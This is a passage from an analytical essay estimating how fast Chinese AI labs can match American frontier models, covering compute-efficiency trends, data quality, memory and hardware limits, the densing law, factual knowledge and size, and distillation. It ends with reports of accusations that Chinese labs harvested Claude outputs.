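The evidence for this at today's scale is still thin. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the compute to which the researchers extrapolated. But the researchers may have underestimated how common such gains are, because they counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model's parameters for each token, as a fixed 2x saving. Forethought cites two studies that found savings of 7x and 20x, both growing with compute.

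Reinforcement learning, the most relevant case for software agents, may also work better on larger models, because small models solve too few of the tasks to give training many successes to reinforce. Forethought considers this likely but says nobody has measured it properly.

### Better data

The other explanation is that most of the gain comes from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few algorithmic improvements of the past three years had a massive effect, and that better data mattered far more than most of them. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, which they would be unlikely to do if it made little difference. Ho adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but gains that grow with scale can't.

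Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data in their experiments, so their results don't count against this view. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, which makes it a poor way to compare models trained on different datasets.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* did vary the data. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

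Multiplying the two savings gives a factor of 44, but using the newest recipe with the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year. The compute savings from the two kinds of progress therefore overlap considerably, even though their effects on the benchmark score were mostly additive.

Better data may matter less for large models. Useless text wastes a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can absorb nearly everything, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the lab has to repeat it many times. The experiment also left out post-training and synthetic data (text that models write for training), and it didn't test programming. It is therefore weak evidence about the current frontier, though it is good evidence about small-scale pre-training.

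Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, improvements to the core algorithm have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the cost would have fallen 100-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

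In 2025, Amodei guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 4 each year. Byrnes suspects this figure includes work that only keeps larger clusters of chips running at full speed. If so, multiplying it by the growth in compute would count some of the same progress twice.

Which explanation is right matters to Chinese labs because they can copy a published algorithm or download a public collection of text, but they can't copy tasks that an American lab has paid experts to write.

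| Source | Method | Period | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Experiments up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, test scores | 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, loss | 2012–2023 | 2.23 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, loss | 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Statistical model, test scores | 2022–2025 | About 3.5 |
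| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, test scores | Up to 2025 | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho's review | Judgement from earlier estimates | 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Least compute for a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60; overall estimate 20 (2 to 200) |

The experiments give the lowest figures, partly because they cover only pre-training and small models. Scher's figures are the highest because they include everything that lets a later model reach an old score with less compute, such as post-training, distillation and practice for the test. A lab that is catching up can use all of these, so the higher figures fit it better. But practice for the test raises scores more than it raises real ability. Ho's 10 times a year is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for matching a benchmark score, but it is probably too high for matching a model's usefulness in real work.

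### From a yearly gain to a date

Suppose the target model took R times as much training compute as the follower has now. The follower's methods improve by a factor of g a year and its compute grows by a factor of h. If its methods are as good today as those behind the target, its effective compute is 1/R of the target's. After t years it has grown by (g × h)^t, and the follower catches up when this equals R:

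t = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

The table gives the wait in months.

| Yearly efficiency gain g | R = 3, constant compute | R = 10, constant compute | R = 30, constant compute | R = 10, compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 40 | 59 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 37 | 13 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 6 |

The yearly efficiency gain matters more than the size of the gap. With constant compute, a lab that is 30 times behind but becomes 10 times more efficient each year catches up sooner than a lab that is 10 times behind and becomes 3 times more efficient each year. Growth in compute matters most when efficiency improves slowly. Tripling compute every year shortens the catch-up time by 25 months if efficiency doubles each year (g = 2), but by less than two months if it improves 50-fold (g = 50).

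To close a tenfold gap in six to twelve months, as in Amodei's forecast, g × h has to be between 10 and 100. If the follower's compute stays constant, Ho's best guess only just reaches 10, which would close the gap in twelve months. If compute triples every year, an efficiency gain of 3.3 times a year is enough to close the gap in twelve months, and closing it in six takes a gain of 33 times a year.

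These waits run only until the lab has enough effective compute, so they exclude the time it then needs to train and test the model. But the American lab also needed time for this before it released the target model, so counting from that release starts the wait too late, which partly offsets the excluded time.

The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that both labs start with equally good methods. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. If the follower's methods are twice as good as those behind the target, a tenfold gap is effectively fivefold, and the wait at g = 10 falls from 12 months to 8. If they are half as good, the wait rises to 16.

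Among models from the same company, after allowing for release period, the one at the 90th percentile was also 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. At g = 10, a factor of 41 equals 19 months of general progress, so the success of a single training run could matter more than a year of such progress. The true spread is probably smaller, because the calculation converts every unexplained difference in scores into compute, including those that come from specialising in the test.

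The formula also treats g and h as independent, but if gains grow with scale, a lab with constant compute gets a lower g than the one measured at the frontier. At Forethought's frontier rate of 3.5 times a year, a tenfold gap takes 22 months to close, while at its fixed-compute rate of 1.9 times a year, it takes 44 months. The table may therefore be too optimistic for labs whose compute isn't growing.

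g is probably not constant either, because the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index began rising faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. More compute could explain part of that, but faster efficiency gains probably explain some of it too. If so, estimates based mainly on older models, such as 3 times a year, are too low for 2026. Efficiency gains could slow again once every lab has adopted the new methods.

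None of these studies measured the efficiency gain for software agents. The mathematics result from Mertens and colleagues suggests that progress can be faster in subjects where a computer can check the answers, such as programming. But agents built for long tasks rely heavily on post-training, and nearly all the data leave out the compute used for it.

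## Whether a smaller model can match a larger one

A lab with fewer chips is limited by memory as well as training compute. A finished model has to fit in the memory of chips that exchange data very quickly, and the memory it needs depends on its total number of parameters. A smaller model can match a much larger one on programming tests if its developer trains it better, but smaller models have shown no sign of catching up on knowledge of rare facts.

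### How much memory a model takes

The memory needed for a model's parameters is

memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Labs typically train with 16 bits per parameter and then use 8 or 4 bits in the finished model. At 4 bits, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes (TB). Moonshot AI's published files take up about 1.56 TB, or 4.5 bits per parameter, because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for every block of parameters and some parts of the model are stored at higher precision. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up about 5.6 TB in the same format, and 10 TB at 8 bits.

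| Linked system | Memory | Room for Kimi K3 (1.56 TB)? | Room for 10 trillion parameters (5.6 TB)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 0.6 TB | No | No |
| Server with 8 B200 chips | 1.4 TB | No | No |
| Server with 8 B300 chips | 2.3 TB | Yes | No |
| Rack with 72 GB200 chips | 14 TB | Yes | Yes |
| Rack with 72 GB300 chips | 20 TB | Yes | Yes |

The chips also need memory for a record of the text that each user's task has produced so far. LMSYS, which develops a program for running large models, puts this at about 27 kilobytes per token for Kimi K3 in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). A task that fills the model's million-token limit takes 28 gigabytes (GB). When a model is split across eight chips in the usual way, each chip keeps its own copy of the record, for a total of 226 GB. Eight GB300 chips have about 0.7 TB left after loading Kimi K3,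 so they could handle at most three such tasks at once. LMSYS instead gave each chip the record for only an eighth of the tokens, which makes room for about 25 tasks.

### Why the chips have to be closely linked

When several chips share a model, they must combine their results in each layer before starting the next. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so every token requires many exchanges, and a slow connection delays all of them. LMSYS raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 44 to 113 tokens a second on eight chips. Faster communication between the chips accounted for 40% of the gain, more than any other kind of improvement.

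Large systems also make a model cheaper to run because more users can share the work of reading its parameters from memory. Kimi K3 consists mostly of small sub-networks called experts. Each layer sends a token to only 16 of its 896 experts, so an expert receives one token in 56 on average. To give each expert 50 tokens at a time, a server has to process about 2,800 tokens together, usually from many different tasks, and it needs memory for all of them. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) recommends running the model on systems with at least 64 linked chips.

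The same limits apply to reinforcement learning, because a model practising a task must generate a lot of text. A lab can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but within each attempt the model writes one token after another. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 uses speeds of 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, a 500,000-token attempt would take 1.2 hours with GLM-5.3 and 3.5 hours with Kimi K3. If each round of training had to wait for the previous one, a lab could fit about 600 rounds into a month with GLM-5.3 and 200 with Kimi K3. Labs can overlap rounds and use faster hardware than their customers get, so the real difference may be smaller.

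Ordinary training needs more memory to store a correction for every parameter and a record of earlier corrections. LMSYS avoided most of this memory use by training only a small add-on to Kimi K3. In 12 hours, with practice and training on the same chips, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. Reinforcement learning on a model of this size is therefore practical, at least for short problems, but software agents need much longer attempts.

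### Nesov's argument about Chinese hardware

Before Kimi K3 came out, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued that Chinese labs lacked the large linked systems they needed. American suppliers were not selling them racks of 72 chips, and it was unclear when the Chinese company Huawei would make enough large systems of its own. Nesov thought that enough total computing power would not help if the servers were too small for the best models. Chinese models had stayed at about a trillion parameters, which fits in an older eight-chip server, while the new American racks could hold 20 to 25 trillion.

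Kimi K3 then came out with 2.8 trillion parameters. It doesn't fit in a single eight-chip H100, H200 or B200 server of the kind Nesov described, so Moonshot must have used newer systems or spread the model over several servers. DeepSeek had already done the latter with its V3 model, which it ran in units of at least 320 chips spread over 40 servers.

Kimi K3 therefore disproves the idea of a one-trillion-parameter ceiling, but not Nesov's broader point that large models are slower and more expensive to run without large linked systems. Moonshot's advice to use 64 linked chips supports that point. The cost was evidently not prohibitive, since Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and later $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, these prices don't show whether Moonshot made money. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need 3.6 times as much memory as Kimi K3, so speed and cost could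 again be a problem at that size.

Moonshot thinks size matters. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that post-training for open models has improved quickly but that most of these models have stayed near one trillion parameters. If that continues, Moonshot expects open models to become more alike while the best closed models move further ahead.

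### More text per parameter

One way to need fewer parameters is to train a small model on more text. Researchers often describe a model's loss with a formula such as

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. (The full formula often includes another constant for the error that no model can avoid.) A smaller N raises the first term, and a larger D can make up for it by lowering the second.

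However, the text and compute needed rise quickly as the model shrinks. Suppose α and β are both 1/3, which is close to published estimates, and a lab has split its compute optimally between N and D, so that the two terms are equal. Halving the parameters without raising the loss then takes 2.5 times as much text and 23% more compute. Cutting them to a quarter takes 14 times as much text and 3.6 times as much compute. At an eighth, the first term alone equals the original sum of both terms, so no amount of text is enough.

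Z.ai trained GLM-5 on more text per parameter than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, or 38 per parameter, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 16 per parameter, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. The models also differ in design and data, so the ratio alone doesn't show which lab made the better choice.

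A better training procedure can also help a model learn more from the same text. Moonshot found in *Kimi K2* (2025) that Muon, a newer procedure, substantially outperformed the usual one with the same model size, text and compute.

### Sparse designs save compute, not memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small part of the network, the router, selects which other parts, the experts, process each token. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, so each token takes about 1/27 of the compute it would take with all parameters active. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters per token.

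This reduces the number of active parameters, but the others must stay in memory because the next token may use them. Based on the dimensions in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the experts hold about 2.7 trillion of the model's parameters. A sparse model therefore needs more memory than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that sparse models are also harder to run, because the router can overload some experts while leaving others idle.

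Two other design choices do reduce memory. Kimi K3 compresses the data that enters its experts to half its usual width, which halves the size of each expert. Moonshot also used 4-bit parameters during post-training so that the model would lose less accuracy from the smaller format. GLM-5.3 has only 27% as many parameters as Kimi K3, but it takes up almost half as much memory (0.75 TB) because it stores each parameter in 8 bits.

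### GLM-5.3: the same base model with more practice

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, which is the model produced by pre-training. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, so comparing the two is an unusually clear test of how much a model can improve without getting larger.

Z.ai trained the model with more compute, on more varied tasks and in more environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, tools and a way to check the result. In a blog post that Constellation Research quotes, the company says it moved from coding exercises towards "real units of expert work", based on how engineers and researchers do their jobs. Z.ai published these scores for both GLM models and for Kimi K3.

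| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 59.8 |

GLM-5.3 came close to Kimi K3 or passed it on all five tests with about a quarter of the parameters. Model size was not the main thing holding GLM-5.2 back on these tasks. The largest gains in the table were on programming and automation, where an agent can practise and a program can check the work. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was only 7.8 points.

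The same pattern suggests that Z.ai may have achieved some of this by concentrating on fewer skills. Interconnects notes that the flagship GLM models have worked only with text, while Kimi K3 also processes images. It adds that a company can more easily build a good final model when it has fewer uses to support. Many labs also buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work.

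The comparison with Kimi K3 also mixes differences in size and post-training, because Moonshot had not yet given its larger model as much post-training as it later would. A fair test of size would give both base models the same post-training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: the same size with more practice

Moonshot had already used a complicated post-training method for Kimi K3. After training the model on examples of good answers, it used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions for different subjects and amounts of reasoning. It then trained a single model to imitate all nine, according to research notes titled *Kimi K3*.

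Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the same size as before, about 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot upgraded Kimi K3 using much more compute in post-training, and improved its reinforcement learning system and its handling of long texts.

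Kimi K3.1 Pro is a less clean experiment than GLM-5.3 because Moonshot also changed the model's design. As Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 24 of the 93 layers previously compared each token with all the earlier text. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, these layers compare each token with only up to 2,048 earlier tokens, selected at each step. This reduces the compute needed to run long tasks and to train on them, but by itself it is unlikely to have made the model much better at programming.

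The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the share of tasks solved rose from about 13% to roughly two thirds. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. One explanation is that the new practice tasks resembled those in Terminal-Bench more closely than those in Moonshot's test. Another is that Kimi K3 had often come close to finishing the Terminal-Bench tasks, so a modest gain in reliability turned many failures into successes. The smaller gain on Moonshot's test is a good reason not to read the fivefold increase on Terminal-Bench as a fivefold gain in general programming ability.

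Kimi K3.1 Pro also overtook GLM-5.3, which solves 42% of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks. This is consistent with larger models gaining more from practice, but Moonshot also had two more months and may have used more compute. The two cases show that post-training can greatly improve a model without changing its size, but size may still matter when both labs have done that post-training.

### The densing law

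The "densing law" turns the idea of doing more with fewer parameters into a rate. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test score. Its density is that count divided by its actual number of parameters. If a model with 2 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

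The researchers trained small reference models in six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted the loss formula to them. They then used larger published models to relate loss to scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. By reversing both steps, they could convert any model's score into effective parameters. Among 29 open models, the highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months.

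The published version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would have fallen about 170-fold in those 26 months, so a model with 400 million parameters would match an earlier one with 70 billion.

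It is easier to believe that a smaller model can match a larger one's test scores than its general usefulness. All five tests in the 2024 version were public, so later developers had more opportunity to train for them. The trend also includes only the record holders, which favours models that do unusually well on these particular tests.

Another problem is that the researchers assumed the reference model had trained on one trillion tokens. A developer who trains the same model on ten trillion tokens will get a higher density, even without a better method. Some of the measured progress therefore comes only from using more training text in place of more parameters, which takes more compute and can't continue indefinitely. The researchers also estimated effective sizes for much larger models from reference models with at most 800 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of GLM-5.3.

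The gains in density came from training better small models, so the law doesn't imply that a lab can take a large model and shrink it. Xiao and colleagues found that removing parameters from a finished model, or training a smaller model to imitate it, usually lowered the density. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, which builds small models, so they have an interest in the result, but they published their method in enough detail for others to criticise it.

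### Factual knowledge still depends on size

Facts are harder to compress than skills. A model can learn one general method for addition and use it on any pair of numbers, but no general method gives the year a university was founded. Recording a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits. Experiments suggest that models store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts.

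*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models on 1,400 questions, ranging from famous facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did. An expert that is inactive for most tokens can still store facts that are used for the rest.

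Li also checked whether newer models knew more than older ones of the same size. If density for facts had doubled as fast as the densing law implies, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It actually rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero.

Benjamin and Lawrence reanalysed the first version of the paper and found serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code gave weak models better scores than the paper's stated method would have. But the result about time held up in every check they made. They also rejected Li's claim to have disproved the densing law. Xiao and colleagues mostly measured skills, while Li measured rare facts, so both trends can be real.

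### How large the American models are

American labs rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders don't know how much a Chinese lab would have to shrink such a model. The available figures are rumours and rough estimates.

| Model | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 trillion | Rumour that scaling01 reports |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | Estimate from factual knowledge, in Li's first version |
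| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 trillion | Benjamin and Lawrence's correction of that estimate |
| GPT-5.5 | About 3 trillion | Estimate that scaling01 reports |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5 trillion | scaling01's reading of a remark by the head of the software company Cursor |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 trillion | Benjamin and Lawrence's estimate from factual knowledge |

The estimates of GPT-5.5's size differ by a factor of more than six, although two of them come from the same set of questions. Li's revised version gives only broad ranges, from about a third of the central figure to three times it. Safety training can also make a model refuse questions it could answer, which makes it look smaller.

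If the figure for Opus 4.8 is about right, Kimi K3 was nearly twice as large as the American model it roughly matched, so scaling01 doesn't consider the match an impressive feat of design. GLM-5.3, at half the estimated size of Opus 4.8, would be a better example of efficient design. The gap in size is large only for the Mythos class, and perhaps only for Mythos itself. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model that Anthropic distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, matching Fable 5 takes fewer than 10 trillion parameters, because Anthropic has already done part of the shrinking.

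### Whether software agents need the facts

For a software agent, skill probably matters more than stored facts, because the agent can read a project's files, open a library's documentation and run the code to see what happens. Facts about a company's private software are not in any public model's parameters, so every model has to read them.

Moonshot's results on Humanity's Last Exam show how tools can make up for some missing knowledge. Without tools, Kimi K3 scored 43.5%, Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. With tools, their scores rose to 56.0%, 57.9% and 63.0%, respectively. Kimi K3's gap with Opus 4.8 shrank from 6.3 points to 1.9, and its gap with Fable 5 shrank from 9.8 to 7.0. The exam also tests reasoning, so missing facts didn't cause all of the original gap.

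Looking things up still takes time and tokens, and an agent has to suspect that a fact exists before it can search for it. A smaller model that has never seen a rare bug in an old database may spend hours testing the wrong explanation, while a larger model recognises the error message at once. This kind of knowledge should matter most in long, unfamiliar projects, which are also the ones we have the least evidence about.

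Post-training can also make a model less likely to invent an answer when it lacks the facts. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate of invented answers fell from 23.4% to 8.3% without any increase in parameters. This drop could have come from declining to answer more often, without learning any new facts. That is useful in an agent, because a model that can detect its own uncertainty can check before answering.

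### From parameters to a date

If the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every T months, the wait until a smaller model can match a larger one is

wait = T × log₂(target's parameters / follower's parameters)

Suppose the target model has 10 trillion parameters, as Mythos Preview is rumoured to have, and the Chinese lab can run a model with 2.8 trillion. The number of parameters needed to match the target would have to fall by a factor of 3.6, or 1.8 halvings. This would take about 6 months at the densing law's rate, or 22 months at a much slower rate of one halving a year. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the lab would be able to run a matching model by October 2026 at the faster rate, or February 2028 at the slower one.

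| Target's parameters | Follower's parameters | Halvings | Wait at one per 3.5 months | Wait at one per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 1.8 | 6 months | 22 months |
| 10 trillion | 0.75 trillion | 3.7 | 13 months | 45 months |
| 5 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 0.8 | 3 months | 10 months |

The faster rate is more plausible for programming benchmarks, because labs can practise for them and GLM-5.3 improved a lot in two months without getting larger. The slower rate is the safer assumption for unfamiliar work, because the densing law has only been measured on short tests. For rare facts, Li's result implies no halving, so the lab would have to build the larger model.

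As with compute, differences between the labs' methods can easily outweigh the trend. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Kimi K3 on several tests, although it was 1.9 doublings smaller and came out only a month later. At the densing law's rate, making up that difference in size should have taken more than six months.

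## Whether efficiency gains make up for less computing power

Efficiency gains help a lab with fewer chips match any given American model sooner, but they don't bring it closer to the frontier if American labs make the same gains. To close the gap, the lab needs gains that the leaders can't use. The best candidate is distillation, which probably makes up for only part of a tenfold difference in compute.

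Suppose an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese one, and both labs triple their compute and become ten times as efficient every year. Each lab's effective compute then grows 30-fold a year. By the catch-up formula, the Chinese lab reaches the American lab's present level after ln 10 / ln 30 years, or about 8 months. But the American lab's effective compute is still ten times as large by then, so the Chinese lab stays about 8 months behind as long as both keep growing at this rate.

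A steady lag doesn't show that better methods have made up for the missing chips, because the shortage still delays the Chinese lab. Fast progress keeps that delay short. If both labs' efficiency only tripled each year, the same tenfold gap would be a lag of 13 months.

### If the leaders adopt the same methods

Vladimir Nesov argues that Chinese labs can't stay ahead through better algorithms, because American labs would adopt the same algorithms and apply them to larger models with more compute. Suppose a Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's compute invents a method that makes training 20 times as efficient. The Chinese lab now has twice the American lab's effective compute. Its lead lasts only until the American lab has learned the method and trained a model with it, which restores the American lab's tenfold advantage.

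This argument is about staying ahead. The Chinese lab would still have passed every American model trained without the method, and the forecasts of 2026 were only about matching particular models.

The argument depends on American labs finding out about the method, which is a safe assumption while most leading Chinese labs publish their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on labs with little compute, notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature. But Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and if other Chinese labs did the same, their inventions would take longer to spread.

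Nesov's argument also assumes that the method works at least as well in larger training runs. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this for the transformer, whose advantage grew with compute. A method that saves the same share of compute at every scale would only restore the old ratio, but that is enough for Nesov's conclusion.

Nesov's hardware premise has weakened. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), Huawei said in September that customers had more than 1,000 of its large linked systems with Ascend 910C chips, and that the next generation was in large-scale commercial use. Together, 64 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips have 9.2 TB of memory, enough for a model with 10 trillion parameters at about 4 bits each. These figures don't show whether the systems are fast and reliable enough to train such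 a model.

Nesov's argument doesn't cover distillation from a stronger model. A lab at the frontier can't copy this saving, because nobody has yet built a stronger model for it to distil.

### Inventing better methods

A tenfold difference in compute is realistic. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the compute could keep up: inventing methods faster, copying them, and learning from stronger models.

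Labs with few chips may produce more inventions, because they have to economise and they lose less when a risky experiment fails than a lab whose training runs are many times larger. DeepSeek, for example, produced two influential methods, one that shrinks the record a model keeps of earlier text and one that reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning.

But inventing takes compute too. Most of the compute AI labs pay for goes into experiments rather than final training runs, partly because researchers have to check that an idea still works at larger scale. American labs also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and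 reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that labs with more compute probably invent faster.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Z.ai likely uses computing power far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. The two views are compatible, because a lab can use its chips better than its rivals and still make fewer discoveries. But Lambert gives no measurement, and part of the apparent efficiency could come from serving fewer kinds of customer.

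### Copying methods: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Copying a technique is quicker than inventing it because the follower knows it can be done. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵.

This comparison overstates DeepSeek's progress by making it look like a tenfold saving in a few months. On Epoch AI's index, the first R1 matched only the preview version of o1, and DeepSeek took 5.3 months to match the full o1. The compute figure for o1 is also based on the assumption that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, an older model, so most of that compute reflects older methods. And reasoning models were an unusual discovery, because a single idea brought a very large gain and took little compute to reproduce once people knew about it.

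Developers can sometimes copy much of a system's performance with little information about it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, but it scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

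Copying takes time even when the follower understands the method at once, because it has to train a new model. If that takes three months and methods improve 10-fold a year, the leader's methods are always 1.8 times as efficient as the follower's. A tenfold compute gap then has the same effect as an 18-fold one, and the lag in the earlier example grows from 8 months to 10.

Copying also hasn't removed the need for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They could skip most of these experiments if they could learn exactly what to do from the leaders' releases.

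The leading labs also copy, possibly faster. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. American labs now copy Chinese ones too. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of post-training its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Copying therefore helps a lab match a particular model sooner, but does much less to close a tenfold gap.

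### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

With distillation, unlike copying a method, the follower gets some of the results of the leader's training without repeating all of it. In the best public example, which uses two sets of Chinese models, DeepSeek had R1 write about 800,000 worked answers (about 4 billion tokens) and used them to train smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI lists the results.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
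|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model is 3.4 points behind R1 on MATH and 12.4 points behind on GPQA. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. Distillation will therefore save much less compute for a lab that wants a generally capable model than for one that only wants to do well on school-style mathematics.

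There is little broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another hint comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require factual knowledge.

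Based on this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. If the reduction is threefold, the 8-month lag in the earlier example falls to about 4 months.

The saving may be smaller for software agents. None of the tests in the table involves a long task. To reason well in many environments, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error through large-scale reinforcement learning, and a follower still has to build those environments and pay for that training.

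### How much Chinese labs depend on distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude without permission. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate technique that labs routinely use on their own models, but objected to competitors using it in violation of the terms of service.

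On September 8, the FBI and two other American security agencies said that six Chinese companies, including Z.ai and Alibaba, had systematically drawn on American models since 2024. Two days later, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 12 million over two weeks in July to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* puts Moonshot's total at more than 23 million from May to July.

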